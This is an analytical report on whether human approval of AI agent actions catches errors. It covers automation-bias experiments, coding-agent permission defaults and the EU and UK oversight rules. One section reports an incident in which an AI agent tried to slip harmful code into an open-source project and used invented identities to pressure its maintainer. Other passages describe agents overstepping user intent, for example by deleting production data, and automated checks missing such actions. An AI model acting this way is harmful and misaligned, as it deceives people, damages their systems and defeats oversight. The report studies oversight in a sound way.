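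*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

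Newer studies report much lower rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong advice in 9 percent of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did so in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

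These low figures are encouraging about automation bias, but they don't imply a high catch rate. The 7 percent is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right. Automation bias here also covers only people who had the correct answer and gave it up. It excludes approvers who would have made the same mistake unaided, though they don't catch the error either.

Automation bias can be rare even when people miss most of an AI's errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted lung diagnosis in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. The pathologists' diagnosis matched the wrong answer in 93 of those 120, so they departed from the AI's error at most 27 times, or 23 percent. Yet automation bias was very rare. The AI had changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one in only 12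 of the 93 cases, and in the other 81 the pathologist's unaided diagnosis was already wrong. Overall accuracy still rose with the AI, so using it was sensible, but the trial gives little support to the idea that the pathologists were catching its mistakes. Presumably the cases a good AI gets wrong are often hard for people too.

Whether approvers catch errors depends on effort as well as knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task. They were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. Approval prompts also make refusing harder than approving, since approving takes one click, while refusing means explaining what is wrong or doing the task another way.

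### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

Ben Green made the general complaint before agents were common, in a review of policies that require human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues cite Green's work for the points that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that governance frameworks contain little about whether a person could realistically meet their requirements at each decision.

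They also argue that the problem gets worse with use, building on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. An operator takes over from a machine only when something unusual happens, which calls for more skill than routine work does, but the machine now does the routine work that would have kept up that skill. They argue that a developer who stops writing code because agents do it gradually loses the ability to judge it, and falls back on shortcuts such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests, as Dissanayake's participants did after an explicit warning.

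Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Companies often train and evaluate their systems on signals of user approval. A tired approver tends to accept a confident summary that is easy to skim, and if the company counts that approval as a success, training favours more such summaries, which make the next approval easier to give without thinking. The loop can arise without anyone intending it, but nobody has yet shown it operating in a deployed agent.

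The evidence for the wider argument is uneven. Attention clearly declines within a session, as Anthropic's testers showed. Skill also matters. In Dissanayake's experiment, self-rated beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though each of these groups had only six or seven people. If years of delegating turn advanced programmers into beginners, catch rates should fall substantially. The claim that delegating has this effect has the weakest support. For it, Mitchell and colleagues rely on self-reports, studies of earlier automation, and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of the experiments here followed approvers for months. Dissanayake's participants who often delegated work to AI did no worse than the others, which is weak evidence against a strong effect.

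Loss of skill is probably a greater threat to a human-approval requirement than fatigue. A firm can rest tired approvers, but if approvers have lost the skill, it may have to retrain people for years and will probably find it easier to drop the requirement.

### Which remedies raise the catch rate

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Employers could plant known errors in an agent's output and give approvers a break or more training when they miss one. They could also enforce rest periods, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. Software could make approvers record their own view before they see the agent's. Approvers should not benefit from what they approve or have to meet output targets.

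The list is drawn from earlier research, and the paper reports no trial of it. The paper also acknowledges that some measures amount to workplace surveillance and that users may dislike systems that discourage overreliance. Most of the measures also make approval more expensive. A firm that already wants to save the approver's pay won't readily add breaks and training unless the catch rate rises enough to justify them. Other researchers have tested a few of these measures or similar ones.

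**Showing approvers more information about the action** has had the best result so far. Hossain and colleagues gave each of four groups a different screen. The group that saw a short description caught 45 percent of the dangerous actions, and the group that saw the action's exact details caught 57 percent. The third group's screen also quoted the user's original instructions and listed everything the agent had done, and that group caught 67.5 percent. The fourth group saw the same facts as the third, reorganised around a sentence that stated the combined effect, for example that the file came from raw invoice rows. It caught 76 percent. The difference between the last two groups might be chance, since the adjusted difference was 7.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

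The facts on these screens came from a separate recorder, not the agent's own account, so an agent that had been misled could not pass false information to the approver. The median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. At €60 an hour, the extra time costs about €0.28 per request. In the worked example, raising the catch rate from 45 to 76 percent would be worth about €3 to society and €0.92 to the firm. Both benefits would be well above the cost if the improvement holds when dangerous requests are rare, which nobody has tested.

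Showing an agent's work more clearly can increase users' misplaced confidence in it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record of steps that a web-browsing agent shows its user. In the final study of 12 people, participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The study was too small to reveal a modest gain in accuracy, so the rise in misplaced confidence is the more useful finding.

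Asking people to approve fewer actions is supposed to leave them more attention for each one. Yan tested this in two ways, and neither raised the catch rate. In one group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent participants only the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. Participants blocked 53.9 percent of the overreach, slightly less than the group asked about every action. In another group, people set standing rules (allow, ask or never) for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Prompts fell from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach. The rules themselves let little through, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Participants then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

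These results are evidence against simply cutting the number of prompts, but Yan's participants spent only about two minutes in total making decisions and never saw more than 18 prompts. Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 prompts, so cutting prompts could still help people who supervise agents all day.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested how often 303 people noticed that someone had tampered with the agent they were using. With a one-time notice, 8.6 percent detected the tampering. Constant reminders raised this to 20 percent, and alerts that interrupted the work raised it to only 25 percent.

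An AI that withholds advice when it is unsure also helps somewhat. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians who received inaccurate AI advice chose the right treatment 50 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent when the system could abstain. But when it could abstain, clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment, perhaps because they took the lack of advice as a reason to do nothing.

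None of these studies fully tested planted errors with feedback, but Dissanayake's experiment comes close. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 28 percent of the silent defects before this feedback and 51 percent afterwards. Everyone got the feedback, so practice may account for some of the gain. The effect of seeing a failure also seems to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between.

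If that pattern holds, an employer would have to plant errors often. If an approver reviews 120 requests an hour and one in 10,000 is harmful, they will see a real danger about once every two working weeks. With one planted error in every 50 requests, they would also see a planted error more than twice an hour. This might bring daily work closer to the experiments in which people caught half or more of the dangers, while adding only about 2 percent more requests.

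None of these experiments tested rotation, rest breaks, or having approvers commit to a view first. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* did make their own estimates before seeing the AI's, which may be one reason they held to them so well, but an approver looking at an unfamiliar command usually has no such estimate.

### A reviewer who refused

People do sometimes stop an agent, and in July 2026 an open-source maintainer stopped one that was actively using deception. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a cybersecurity exercise with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI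 has found no resulting harm.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a university student spotted the danger and warned the maintainer. The student did not know that the accounts arguing back belonged to an AI agent, and began to doubt the finding. Running the code in an isolated environment and examining it with the help of another AI model resolved that doubt.

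Almost all the conditions of this review made a dangerous change easier to catch than it would be at a permission prompt in a coding session. The maintainer was protecting their own project and had not asked for the change, so they lost nothing by refusing it, and they could take as long as they needed to review it. A second person looked at the proposal and tested what the code did instead of relying on the submitter's description. Mitchell and colleagues recommend several of these conditions, and a firm could reproduce them for a few important actions a day, but hardly for every command.

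A single success doesn't show how often maintainers catch harmful changes, because the ones they accept without noticing aren't counted. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Its planned changes include tighter limits on internet access and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

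## What users and firms do when approval is optional

No law requires programmers to approve what their coding agents do. Several vendors compete to sell these agents, and the software records which settings people choose. Coding agents are therefore the best-recorded case of what happens to human approval when it is optional and vendors are competing. Claude Code, which has the most published data, asked users to approve each action by default until August 2026, but many users had stopped approving each action well before then.

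### From asking a person to asking a model

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file edit and shell command (an instruction to the operating system). Users who disliked this could run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what its commands can reach, but then they had to configure each new capability. They could also turn off all the prompts with the "dangerously-skip-permissions" setting. According to Anthropic, users accepted 93 percent of the prompts they saw.

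In March 2026 Anthropic released a preview of auto mode, which replaces the human approver with an automated check, to customers on its Team plan. By August, users were approving 97 percent of prompts. On August 14 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. It had stopped charging those customers for the computing the check uses. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, but the company planned to change their default within about a month. On October 22 it announced that most Claude apps would get the same default on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

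Users refused 7 in 100 prompts in the first report and 3 in 100 in the second. Better models may have proposed fewer bad commands, or people may have read the prompts less carefully. Clicking "don't ask again" removes routine prompts and leaves the more doubtful ones, which might be expected to raise the refusal rate. But the two figures may come from different groups of users, so the fall is only suggestive.

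The new default mostly affected people who were still approving actions by hand. It removed human approval for everyone it switched automatically to auto mode. Anthropic's engineers had written that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Anthropic did not override users who had chosen a different default, although it invited some of them to switch. Someone who had set Claude Code to skip every prompt could therefore keep doing so, even though auto mode would have added a check.

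### Ways around the prompts

By June 2026, two months before the change, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed any shell command and another 43 percent allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. The second exemption is nearly as broad as the first, because an agent can delete files with a Python program as easily as with a shell command. It isn't clear whether the 5 and 43 percent figures are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share of users with an almost total exemption was either about 48 percent or about 24 percent. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

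At least once, 62 percent of users had turned approval prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure overstates how many had given up on approval, because it includes people who silenced only one harmless command. The share of interactive sessions that began with prompts off, 25 percent, is a better measure. The 97 percent approval rate excludes those sessions because it covers only the prompts people saw.

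OpenAI found the same habits among users of Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of users in the company's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python". It also describes a settings file that always allowed the agent to launch another copy of itself with all restrictions off. People at a company that builds these agents presumably know the risks, so better warnings alone would probably not have kept them approving commands one by one.

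Per-action approval was therefore failing as a voluntary practice before Anthropic changed the default. This strengthens the company's case for auto mode, since for many users the realistic alternative was no check at all. It is weaker evidence about whether people would abandon a requirement that interrupted them only a few times a day.

### Why people read plans and wave through commands

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of its requests to take a single action. They probably reject most of these plans because they want the work done differently, not because the plans are dangerous. A plan is written in ordinary language, arrives before the work starts, and concerns something the user has an opinion about. A request to run a command comes in the middle of a task, often in notation that takes effort to read, and refusing it holds up the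 work.

This suggests that approval lasts best where the answer affects whether users get what they want. Users don't need a rule to make them read a plan, because a bad plan wastes their time. Some of the difference may also arise because people who ask for a plan have chosen to be consulted. Users can reject many plans as a matter of taste, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes.

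CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026), a survey of 203 users of coding agents, found a similar pattern. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. They checked the code, which they would have to live with, much more carefully than the commands the agent ran while writing it.

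### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed how supervision changes as people gain experience. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 percent of sessions ran with full auto-approval, meaning that the agent never waited for consent. By 750 sessions the share was above 40 percent. Interruptions also became more common. Users with around 10 sessions stopped the agent in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

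Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approval to monitoring as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. But the trend may partly reflect which users stayed. The study covered people who had signed up since mid-September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February 2026 had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start.

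More interruptions also don't necessarily mean more protection. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions), and another 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but none of the leading reasons was danger. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of steps uninterrupted. The longest turns had also grown from under 25 to over 45 minutes in about three months, and few people will watch an agent closely for that long.

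Anthropic argues from these findings that rules requiring humans to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that regulators should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. Anthropic sells the agents that such rules would slow down, but its point about approving every action is sound, given how quickly catch rates fell in its experiment with paid testers.

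The advice is much less persuasive against a narrow requirement. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that use Anthropic's models through its programming interface, 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. A rule that covered only those would require consent about once in 125 actions. At 30 seconds per request, that would add an average of 24 seconds to a job of 100 actions. The share is rough, because a model classified each action from limited context and long coding jobs with many small edits dominate the sample. But even if the true share were five times as high, the average delay would be two minutes per job. The software would still have to recognise irreversible actions before they run.

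### Whether less approval meant more harm

Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At a severity of 7 or more, which includes deleting rows from a live database, 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level.

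These are percentages of flagged sessions, and the safety system could flag sessions differently in the two modes. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 20 of which caused serious harm. If the system flagged 320 manual sessions and 830 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode or what triggered a flag, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

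Users also choose the mode to suit the work. Some switch back to manual approval when they work on live infrastructure, as Anthropic advises, because an agent can damage production systems there. Manual approval would then look worse because people use it for riskier jobs. Longer sessions bias the comparison against auto mode, since an agent in that mode may take many more actions per session and so have more chances to cause harm.

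If a user has a standing rule that allows every Python command, an agent in a manual session can do damage without triggering a prompt, whereas auto mode ignores rules that broad. Part of the 6.3 percent may therefore come from actions that no approver saw. The comparison is a fair test of manual approval as people set it up, but it doesn't show what would happen if a person had to approve every dangerous action.

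A person might make up for one weakness in the automated check. When Anthropic's engineers tested an early version on 52 real cases in which an employee's agent had overstepped, it missed about nine (17 percent). In most of the misses they examined, the software detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. The person who gave the instruction knows what they meant, so they should be unusually good at catching this kind of error. The paid testers caught few of the commands that the software missed, but they were not working on their own projects.

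### The reward for dropping approval

The most direct estimate of what a firm gains by removing approval prompts is Anthropic's figure for business users of auto mode, about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes, which colleagues can review before they become part of the product). However, keener users may have switched first, and evidence from another company makes this a serious concern. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that early adopters of AI coding tools there had been nearly two standard deviations more productive than their colleagues before they adopted the tools.

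He and colleagues studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3 by April 2026. They attribute an increase of about 46 percent to AI use, after comparing each developer with their own earlier record and allowing for changes that affected everyone.

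The company did not double its reviewing capacity to match:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of people reviewing | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were about 310 afterwards. The number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, from 11 to about 99. People also reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, and they kept up mainly by approving without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before.

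Human review declined at this company even though management's order was only about output. Management counted merged pull requests and gave no credit for reading them carefully. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. A firm's human-approval requirement can erode in the same way if managers measure speed and nobody measures what approvers catch.

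The drop in reviews did no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though such measures can miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain. Many of the lost reviews may have been adding little, in which case the company gave up less than the fall from 89 to 68 percent suggests.

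More pull requests also don't mean that a firm sells proportionally more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates, from data on more than 100,000 developers, that the full range of AI coding tools raised commits (saved bundles of code changes) by 180 percent, but projects by only 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. The paper attributes the difference to human work later in the process, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew but total use of new apps did not.

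Agents that work alongside the developer raised pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent. If the same ratio applied to auto mode, 25 percent more pull requests would mean about 8 percent more releases. That advantage would be modest, and a careful firm could forgo it more easily than a 25 percent gain. The estimate is only a rough guide to unsupervised work. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for fully autonomous agents, because those agents cannot release software directly.

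The same bottleneck puts more pressure on the human steps that remain. Demirer and colleagues find that AI output and human effort are strong complements, so more of one is worth little without more of the other. Once code is quick to write, a firm gains much more from shortening review than from writing code even faster. It may therefore gain only a little from removing permission prompts and more from removing the person who approves the finished change, which Demirer and colleagues observed one company starting to do.

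### What OpenAI and Microsoft made the default

OpenAI and Microsoft both offer an automated check but have kept a person as the default approver. If vendors were losing many customers over human approval, the two companies would probably have followed Anthropic's change of default quickly.

OpenAI's Codex works freely inside the user's project folder, with no network access, and asks before it exceeds those limits. By default the request goes to the user, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In September 2026 OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions page, still recommended asking for approval for most tasks. Desktop app users had to turn on automatic review in the settings before they could select it.

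Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, likewise starts with manual permissions, except in sessions where the agent works in a separate copy of the project, which always run without approval. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* also describes an "assisted" level, at which a language model assesses each action and passes doubtful ones to the user, and a level that allows everything. In June 2026 Techzine reported that VS Code had enabled Autopilot, a mode without approval prompts, by default for all users. The November documentation still lists manual permissions as the default, so the June release probably made Autopilot available to everyone but did not turn it on.

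Both companies' manual settings interrupt people less than Claude Code's old default did. VS Code runs common read-only commands without asking, and Codex asks only at the edge of its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and 720 would have needed a person's approval. With automatic review, a model approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found another way forward in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

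The drop from 720 interruptions to three is large, and OpenAI's own use reflects it. By the end of April 2026, automatic review accounted for most of the company's internal use of the Codex desktop app, measured by the amount of text the models processed. That measure gives more weight to long jobs, which benefit most from running unattended, so it doesn't show that most employees had switched. Still, OpenAI was recommending human approval to its customers while doing much of its own work without it. A default that requires approval only for actions that would go outside the sandbox seems to last longer than one that requires it for every action, but it can still produce hundreds of requests, nearly all of them harmless.

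### Where firms still ask a person

Some firms that adopted auto mode kept human approval for particular actions. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), engineers at three of Anthropic's customers describe their habits. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but returns to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's pull request for him. Chad Kunsman of Gusto, a business software company, checks each action by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people.

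Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so their examples don't show how common such habits are, but they do show which approvals people keep when nobody requires them to. A wrong message embarrasses the person who appears to have sent it, and an engineer who breaks a live system has to answer for it. As Kunsman puts it, "you're still responsible for what happens". Both cases fit the break-even condition, since the person who decides bears much of the loss.

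Nuro's history also suggests that a firm's lawyers and security staff can slow the move to unsupervised agents. Engineers there disliked the approval prompts, but the company thought it too dangerous to let them skip all of them. Before auto mode existed, Zhou built a substitute in which a small model approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Employers can also enforce limits on skipping prompts, and GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) describes one way.

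Other firms accept more risk. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a project with five developers in which Claude Code runs with its permission prompts off. The company deployed the system to production 232 times in 126 days. Written specifications and automated tests take the place of the prompts. They can catch faulty code but won't necessarily stop a destructive command while the agent is working.

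There is little evidence from outside software. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Across all fields, 73 percent of actions appeared to involve a person in some way, but the true share is probably lower because the model that classified them sometimes misclassified actions with no human involvement. Supervision also varied widely by task. On a ten-point scale of autonomy, agents that retrieved patient records averaged 3.2, while agents that traded cryptocurrency averaged 7.7, although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

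Anthropic suggests that people may give up approval more slowly in law, medicine and finance, because checking an agent's work there can take as much expertise as doing it. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, which helps them learn when to trust an agent. But checks that take more expertise also cost more, which gives a firm more reason to drop them once it trusts the agent. It is hard to say which effect will be stronger until someone records approval in those fields as closely as Anthropic has in coding.

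## Laws that require a human decision and how they have held

Users and vendors of coding agents could drop approval because no law required it. Many laws do give people a role in automated decisions. Some are human-approval requirements, which forbid an action until a person has agreed to it. Others require only that a person be able to intervene, so a firm can comply by monitoring the system without making it wait for approval. Legislators call both "human oversight", which makes it easy to overestimate how much approval the law requires.

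Firms have little reason to fight a rule that lets a person intervene, since it costs them little when nobody does, but a rule that makes the system wait for human approval costs them money on every decision.

### What Article 14 requires

The best-known oversight rule for AI is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, and nearly all of it concerns the power to intervene. It applies to high-risk systems, which include software for screening CVs, marking exams and assessing loan applications, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that manages a software company's database would normally fall outside this category, so Article 14 would not have required anyone to approve the PocketOS deletion.

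The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Nothing in this list obliges the overseer to use any of these abilities before the system acts. A bank whose software refuses loans overnight could probably satisfy Article 14 if trained staff can reverse the refusals in the morning, though data protection law might still prohibit the practice.

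Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each of them would notice half of the false matches and their errors are independent, together they stop 75 percent. If the second person just trusts the first one's signature, the figure stays at 50 percent.

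This rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate. Police and border forces are the most obvious users of the technology, so governments can remove the requirement from many of the cases where a false match would do the most harm. Recital 73 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. It says the check should not be an unnecessary burden and suggests that an automatic log of the two confirmations may be enough. But a log can only prove that two people clicked, not that they checked the match carefully. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers who clicked "approve" missed most of the dangerous commands.

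Inspectors will face the same difficulty with the rest of Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. With a checklist, inspectors can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended training. To measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, someone has to plant errors, and it takes roughly 100 of them to estimate that share to within ten percentage points. A large bank could afford to do this every year. If regulators accept checklists, firms will have good reason to buy the cheapest oversight that passes.

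### Postponed six days before it applied

Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The final text, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, a delay of a year.

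*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the legislators' official reasons for the delay. The technical standards that tell providers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise the system. Recital 2 describes the resulting compliance burden as heavier than expected, and recital 40 adds that starting on time risked increasing costs significantly. The EU's competitiveness was also a motive. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* describes the wider package as an effort to simplify digital rules for that purpose.

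The Commission had first suggested that the duties begin before the new dates if the standards were ready. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, hoping to make the timetable more predictable. To get them, they accepted the latest start the Commission had proposed.

Consumer groups objected to the proposed delay. *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau) quotes Agustín Reyna of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who called the proposal deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, warned that a biased model could deny people loans without their knowledge. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay and wanted the Commission to go further. Francine Cunningham, regulatory and public affairs director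 at the law firm Bird & Bird, expected some resistance in Parliament because the process skipped the usual impact assessments and consultations.

The official reasons have some merit. Hanane Taidi, who heads an association of companies that assess compliance, said that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, and that the system could not fully function without them. A provider in one of those countries might have had nobody to certify its product. But governments caused much of this problem themselves. A legislature that cared most about keeping the start date could have published temporary guidance or set lighter penalties for the first year, but this one postponed the date, which industry also wanted.

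What happens in December 2027 could help separate the two explanations. If the EU postpones the duties again even though the standards are ready, unfinished standards will not explain the new delay.

### What the delay exempts for good

For some systems the delay is permanent. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system that reaches the EU market before December 2, 2027 has to meet the requirements only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. Recital 39 extends this exemption to later copies of the same model, so a company can launch a product in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without adding the oversight features, if the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

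That last condition limits the damage, because AI products change quickly. A provider that replaces the underlying model with a much better one may well have changed the design enough to lose the exemption. The exemption probably most benefits companies whose products rarely change, such as a CV-screening tool that nobody has redesigned in years. It also gives those companies a new reason not to improve their products.

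The Omnibus kept the wording of Article 14 but narrowed its reach. The definition of a "safety component", which determines whether much of the AI inside regulated products counts as high-risk, no longer includes software used only for convenience, efficiency or user assistance. That seems reasonable, since AI whose failure would endanger people still qualifies, according to Orrick. For machinery, the oversight duties will now come through a separate act that the Commission has yet to adopt.

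A smaller change directly affects how often overseers catch errors. Firms used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to work with it. Now they have to take measures to support that understanding, which is easier to satisfy and harder to enforce. Firms can still list someone as an overseer on a checklist even if that person doesn't understand the system.

Although the legislators loosened some rules, they gave the EU's AI Office more power to investigate and inspect. They also kept the requirement that providers register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules.

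### The older rule against purely automated decisions

A much older EU rule comes closer to requiring human approval. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The GDPR has applied since 2018, and Article 22 is based on a similar rule in a 1995 directive.

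Article 22 of the GDPR lets software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Otherwise, a human must take a real part in the decision before it takes effect. In the contract and consent cases, the firm must let the person ask for human intervention, explain their side and contest the result.

A firm could try to get around Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee who always accepts the software's answer. Courts have been fairly strict about that. In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused someone a loan after Germany's best-known credit agency gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise,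 the Court reasoned, firms could escape Article 22 by splitting the work between two companies. It also read Article 22 as a general ban that applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had reached a similar conclusion about Uber a few months earlier. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said that its staff reviewed such cases. The court found that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic.

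So judges are willing to treat nominal approval as no approval at all, which is encouraging for supporters of these requirements. But both rulings came years after the disputed decisions and depended on someone persisting with a complaint. The SCHUFA test is also vague. A lender that follows the score in 97 percent of cases may be drawing on it too strongly, or the score may simply be right that often. As with the permission prompts in Claude Code, the approval rate alone can't show which is true, so a court would have to know what happened in the cases where the score was wrong.

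### Britain moves the person to after the decision

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D on February 5, 2026. A UK firm may now let software alone make significant decisions about people in most circumstances, but the firm must tell them about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and have a person intervene if they ask. Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, are still more tightly restricted.

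Under the old rule, if a lender didn't qualify for an exception, a member of staff had to consider each application before the lender could refuse it. Under the new rule, the software can refuse the applicant at once, and a person looks at the case only if the applicant complains.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software wants to refuse 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. If staff read every case beforehand and catch 40 percent of the mistakes, 40 people get their loans without having to do anything. If staff instead read only the cases that applicants contest, they also have the applicant's own evidence, so they might correct 80 percent of the mistakes they see. But if only one in ten refused applicants asks for a review, staff read 100 cases, about 10 of them wrong refusals, and correct eight.

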